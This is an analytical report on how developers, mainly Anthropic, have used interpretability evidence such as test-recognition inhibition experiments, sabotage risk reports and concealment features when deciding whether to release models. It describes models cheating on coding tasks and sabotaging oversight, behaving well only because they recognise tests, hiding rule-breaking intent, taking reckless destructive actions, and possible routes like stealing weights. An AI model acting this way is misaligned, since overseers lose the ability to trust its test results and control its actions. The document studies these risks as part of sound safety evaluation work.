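If a fault arises by itself, a red team can't have made it artificially easy or hard to detect. Wang and colleagues found one such fault in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI used internally. The model suggested suicide to users who had not raised the subject, and training on harmless human data made this worse. The researchers also found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. One of these models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet the toxic-persona feature was more active in it. They had rewarded the cheating but not the deception that came with it, so this model is better evidence that the feature can detect faults it wasn't selected for than another model trained on bad advice would be.

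Anthropic has also used its auditing agents on Claude 4 models and found several notable behaviours. The agents can therefore find behaviours in a model that nobody has tampered with, but we can't calculate a detection rate from this result because nobody knows how many they missed. Known natural faults are probably also easier to find than undiscovered ones.

A company can use a natural fault to test a method only if it found the fault without that method, for example through users' complaints. It can then apply the method, with its existing cutoff, to the faulty model and to an earlier version without the fault, and have an auditor compare the two without knowing which is which. The invented company, with about ten natural false passes a day, would have 29 to test its detector on within three days. Because they would all come from one assistant, they would show how well the detector works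 on that assistant's sessions, but not how many faulty assistants the company would catch. A company that has never confirmed a case of sabotage can test for it only with planted faults. It should then report how many it caught, how it planted them and how many honest models it wrongly flagged.

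## How developers have used internal evidence in release decisions

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even if they have never confirmed a case of sabotage to test their detectors on. Anthropic explains such decisions in the system cards it publishes with its models, which describe the models' abilities and safety tests, and in separate risk reports. Several of these documents include evidence from inside the model and show how much weight the company gave it.

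### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it with honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems it won't be caught. In one, a compliance scan is about to reveal that an AI assistant has been leaking a company's techniques, and a maintenance window would let it delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions on 100 such prompts, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, took them on about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

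Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment on 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent the idea of being tested. Ten were dictionary features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one. The researchers computed each of these four directions by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for the other. The researchers then inhibited one direction at a time, by pushing the activations the opposite way at every token, and repeated the tests.

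| Test | Responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions with a direction inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Inhibiting ten random features with the same strength as the chosen features produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the misaligned actions seen when the chosen features were inhibited. In longer simulated conversations, inhibiting the "Fake or suspicious content" feature made the model keep a mine at full production after learning that the runoff was poisoning villages. The extra misbehaviour was mostly going along with harmful instructions, and the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

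The size of the effect is less certain. The 8–9% figure is the highest result from 14 directions, and the researchers adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest effect that left the responses coherent. With nine cases in 100, the 95% interval is roughly 4–16%, so the experiment can't establish that the inhibited model behaved better than Sonnet 4. The researchers don't report setting in advance an effect size that would have counted against release.

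Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted misaligned responses when it didn't manipulate them. It sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, four of the features did so only slightly better than chance, and Anthropic stressed that they "do not explain most of the variance". A rule that findings must explain at least 80% of the variance would have ruled this one out, even though it was relevant to safety because it gave people a reason to distrust a score of zero.

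Anthropic still released the model and judged it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems released so far. One reason was that it behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models even when its recognition of tests was inhibited. The finding mainly changed the company's confidence in its tests. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests and recommended that audits of a model's internals become a standard part of testing before release.

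### A cleaner experiment on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar experiment with four directions, all inhibited at the same relative strength. The controls came from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Inhibiting one of the four directions, which contrasts being tested with having a conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mostly cooperation with harmful requests. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in three honeypot tests. Scores on two sets of biology tasks did not change, so the researchers found no sign that the model was hiding its knowledge on those tasks.

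These null results are weak evidence, because the intervention left much of the test recognition in place. Researchers measured this with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each response in a blackmail scenario and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Inhibition substantially reduced the share of responses counted as test-aware, but that share remained fairly high. However, the measure could exaggerate awareness. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would count about 64% of responses as aware even if none were.

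The increase in harmful cooperation is also hard to interpret. Opus 4.6 may refuse more often in tests than in real use, in which case the tests overstate its safety. But Anthropic points out that assessing whether a request is staged may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in real conversations as well as in tests. If so, inhibiting the direction removed a useful skill, and the ordinary test results may be accurate.

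The comparison that reassured Anthropic about Sonnet 4.5 would have been less favourable for Opus 4.6. With inhibition, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did without it, although less often than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 would have failed a rule that an inhibited model must behave no worse than its uninhibited predecessor, but that rule would have been harsh, since Opus 4.5 may itself have benefited from recognising tests. Anthropic had no such rule, and it released Opus 4.6 after concluding that none of the increases in misbehaviour it had seen were large enough to affect its assessment.

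### The argument that Anthropic dropped

The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 led to a fuller attempt to explain why a model was safe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's 60-page report on whether Opus 4 might commit sabotage. The work took about six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Bowman and his colleagues called it a risk report because "safety case" suggests rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics that AI safety lacks.

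They had planned to make three largely independent arguments: that the model lacked the ability to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of doing so, and that the company would notice and stop an attempt. The second argument could use interpretability. If each argument had a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all three would be wrong only 1 time in 1,000.

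None of the arguments was strong enough. Without monitoring, current models could already do considerable damage, and no leading developer had all the infrastructure needed to make a compelling argument about monitoring. Bowman thought the argument about intentions almost worked, and was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign aims. But he could not rule out rare failures in which something in a conversation makes a model depart from its usual character and gives the misaligned version a chance to do harm. Interpretability results about ordinary behaviour would not remove this doubt because they could miss such rare failures, just as an average score can hide the invented assistant's false passes.

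The team instead described nine ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as stealing its own weights or tampering with safety experiments. It defended a few dozen smaller claims about the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards, then used this evidence to explain, in a couple of pages on each of the nine, why it judged the risk to be low. Internal evidence could support some of these claims, but the conclusion no longer depended on proving that the model had good intentions.

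Working on a real model also revealed which evidence would have been most useful. An interpretability method that the company had not prioritized could have made part of the argument much stronger, and two or three of the nine routes depended on a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking. Bowman considered such discoveries a good reason for other developers to do the same exercise.

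### Claude Mythos Preview and the change in the risk rating

By April 2026, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) uses two main arguments, about whether the model would attempt harm and whether an attempt would succeed. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Part of the first argument relies on experience with earlier models. Anthropic thought these models were not capable of hiding a consistent harmful aim through months of heavy use, and it had seen no warning signs. It was "further reassured" by a limited amount of interpretability work on recent models. Anthropic based the argument mainly on the models' abilities and behaviour, and the internal evidence added confidence.

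The internal evidence from Mythos Preview was less reassuring. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the model's system card, researchers regularly found representations of rule-breaking, concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, says the researchers used a dictionary of features, with labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass", trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They used the model's gradients to estimate which features mattered most. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki page that quotes the card, reports that the model internally considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

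Interpretability researchers also had a formal part in the decision to use the model inside the company. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while these researchers and colleagues from alignment and security ran about a dozen quick assessments. Anthropic gave access to only a limited group of customers. Delaney and colleagues report that it did so because the model could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities, not because of the signs of concealment.

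Later system cards reported similar findings. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability evidence indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

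In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes this to Anthropic's greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Internal signs of concealment had already been public for months, so the models' behavior explains the change more clearly than the internal evidence does. Outsiders can't tell whether the internal evidence made the company take the incidents more seriously.

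In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still listed the rating as "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) cites an automated audit of behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios to support its claim about the model's alignment.

All these cases come from one company. Other developers have also produced internal evidence. Google DeepMind developed probes to detect cyberattack requests, and OpenAI studied the toxic-persona feature to explain model faults. Neither example shows how much weight the company gives such evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

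### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic gave METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, an unredacted version of the report on Opus 4 and let it request information from many parts of the company. According to Bowman, METR disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low. A separate team inside Anthropic reached the same conclusion. METR reviewed the whole argument, so its agreement doesn't show that it would have found the internal evidence persuasive by itself.

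Reviewers without such access have mostly questioned how much confidence the published evidence supports. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* interprets the inhibition experiments much as Anthropic did and notes that they do not suggest the model is secretly misaligned. A commenter in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* is more cautious about relying on good behaviour in tests, because a scheming model's best strategy would usually be to misbehave only very rarely. A low rate of misbehaviour on 100 prompts can't rule out such a model, even if researchers inhibit its recognition of tests.

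The outside analysis *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises tests, and that written reasoning can omit what matters. It also objects that most of the models grading Opus 4.8 came from the same family, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The activation-oracle measure for Opus 4.6 has a similar problem, since another Claude model decided whether the oracle's descriptions mentioned a test. The critique claims that some of the verdicts are stated with more confidence than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

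### Amodei's aim for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Little time remains, and the published evidence falls well short of that goal. In the AuditBench tests, the best tool for finding planted faults did not use the model's internals, and interpretability tools slightly reduced the success rate on models trained more strongly not to confess their faults.

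Researchers now examine the internals of commercial models before release, and they find signs of concealment and test recognition that do not appear in the models' written reasoning. It is hard to tell how close these examinations come to detecting most problems, because that would require counting the problems they missed.

### Leads for investigation or numerical criteria

There is no numerical threshold for internal evidence in the accounts of the inhibition experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, in Bowman's talk, or in the description of how Anthropic assessed the risk from Mythos Preview. Other developers, or other parts of Anthropic's reports, may have one. Anthropic does use numerical thresholds for other decisions. For Opus 5.5, one question was whether AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own development.

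One argument for treating internal findings as leads to investigate is that researchers can't set a cutoff for something they don't expect. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that a triangle's area was 24 but kept writing 48, the answer Anthropic had mistakenly rewarded. Researchers traced the model's answer to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while it read the question, which supported the explanation that it had memorised the wrong answer. The finding was useful because someone could compare it with the training label, and no general score would have identified the mistake.

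A signal's strength can also be a poor guide to its importance, as with the weakly predictive features in Sonnet 4.5. A rule that blocks a release at any sign of concealment would be too strict, since it might block a model for understanding concealment in a spy novel. Experts can investigate such a finding with other methods before deciding what it means. A fixed threshold also gives a company under pressure a target to train towards, which could remove the signal without fixing the problem.

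Supporters of numerical criteria can reply that expert judgement lets a company justify a release after almost any finding. The shift in comparisons between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 shows how this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A favourable comparison with the predecessor supported the release, but no rule required Anthropic to explain why a less favourable one was acceptable. Employees who want to release a model also have a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation of an ambiguous result. Outsiders can challenge a company over a missed threshold much more easily than over an expert's overall impression.

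Anthropic's experience with capability thresholds offers support for both fixed thresholds and judgement. The company had set benchmark scores below which it could easily conclude that a model didn't need the next level of safeguards for automated AI research. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores. Anthropic still concluded that the model didn't need the safeguards, relying mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its employees. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a detailed outside review by thezvi, agreed that the model could be released under the existing safeguards, but complained that the process now relied on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". Someone who favours judgement could answer that the benchmarks had become too easy to settle the question. But without published thresholds, the reviewer would have had much less basis for objecting.

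Anthropic also depended less on the disputed judgement because it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model clearly crossed the threshold. A developer could use internal evidence similarly, by investigating further when a measurement crosses a set value and having people decide whether to release the model.

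For example, the invented company could inhibit test recognition in its assistant on 300 staged sessions. It could commit in advance to a pilot of 300,000 ordinary sessions if false passes rose by at least 3 percentage points more than they did when it inhibited random directions. The 3-point threshold would be as arbitrary as the team's 80% cutoff for its circuit, and a smaller effect could still matter. But if the result met the threshold, a manager who wanted to skip the pilot would have to give a reason that others could judge.
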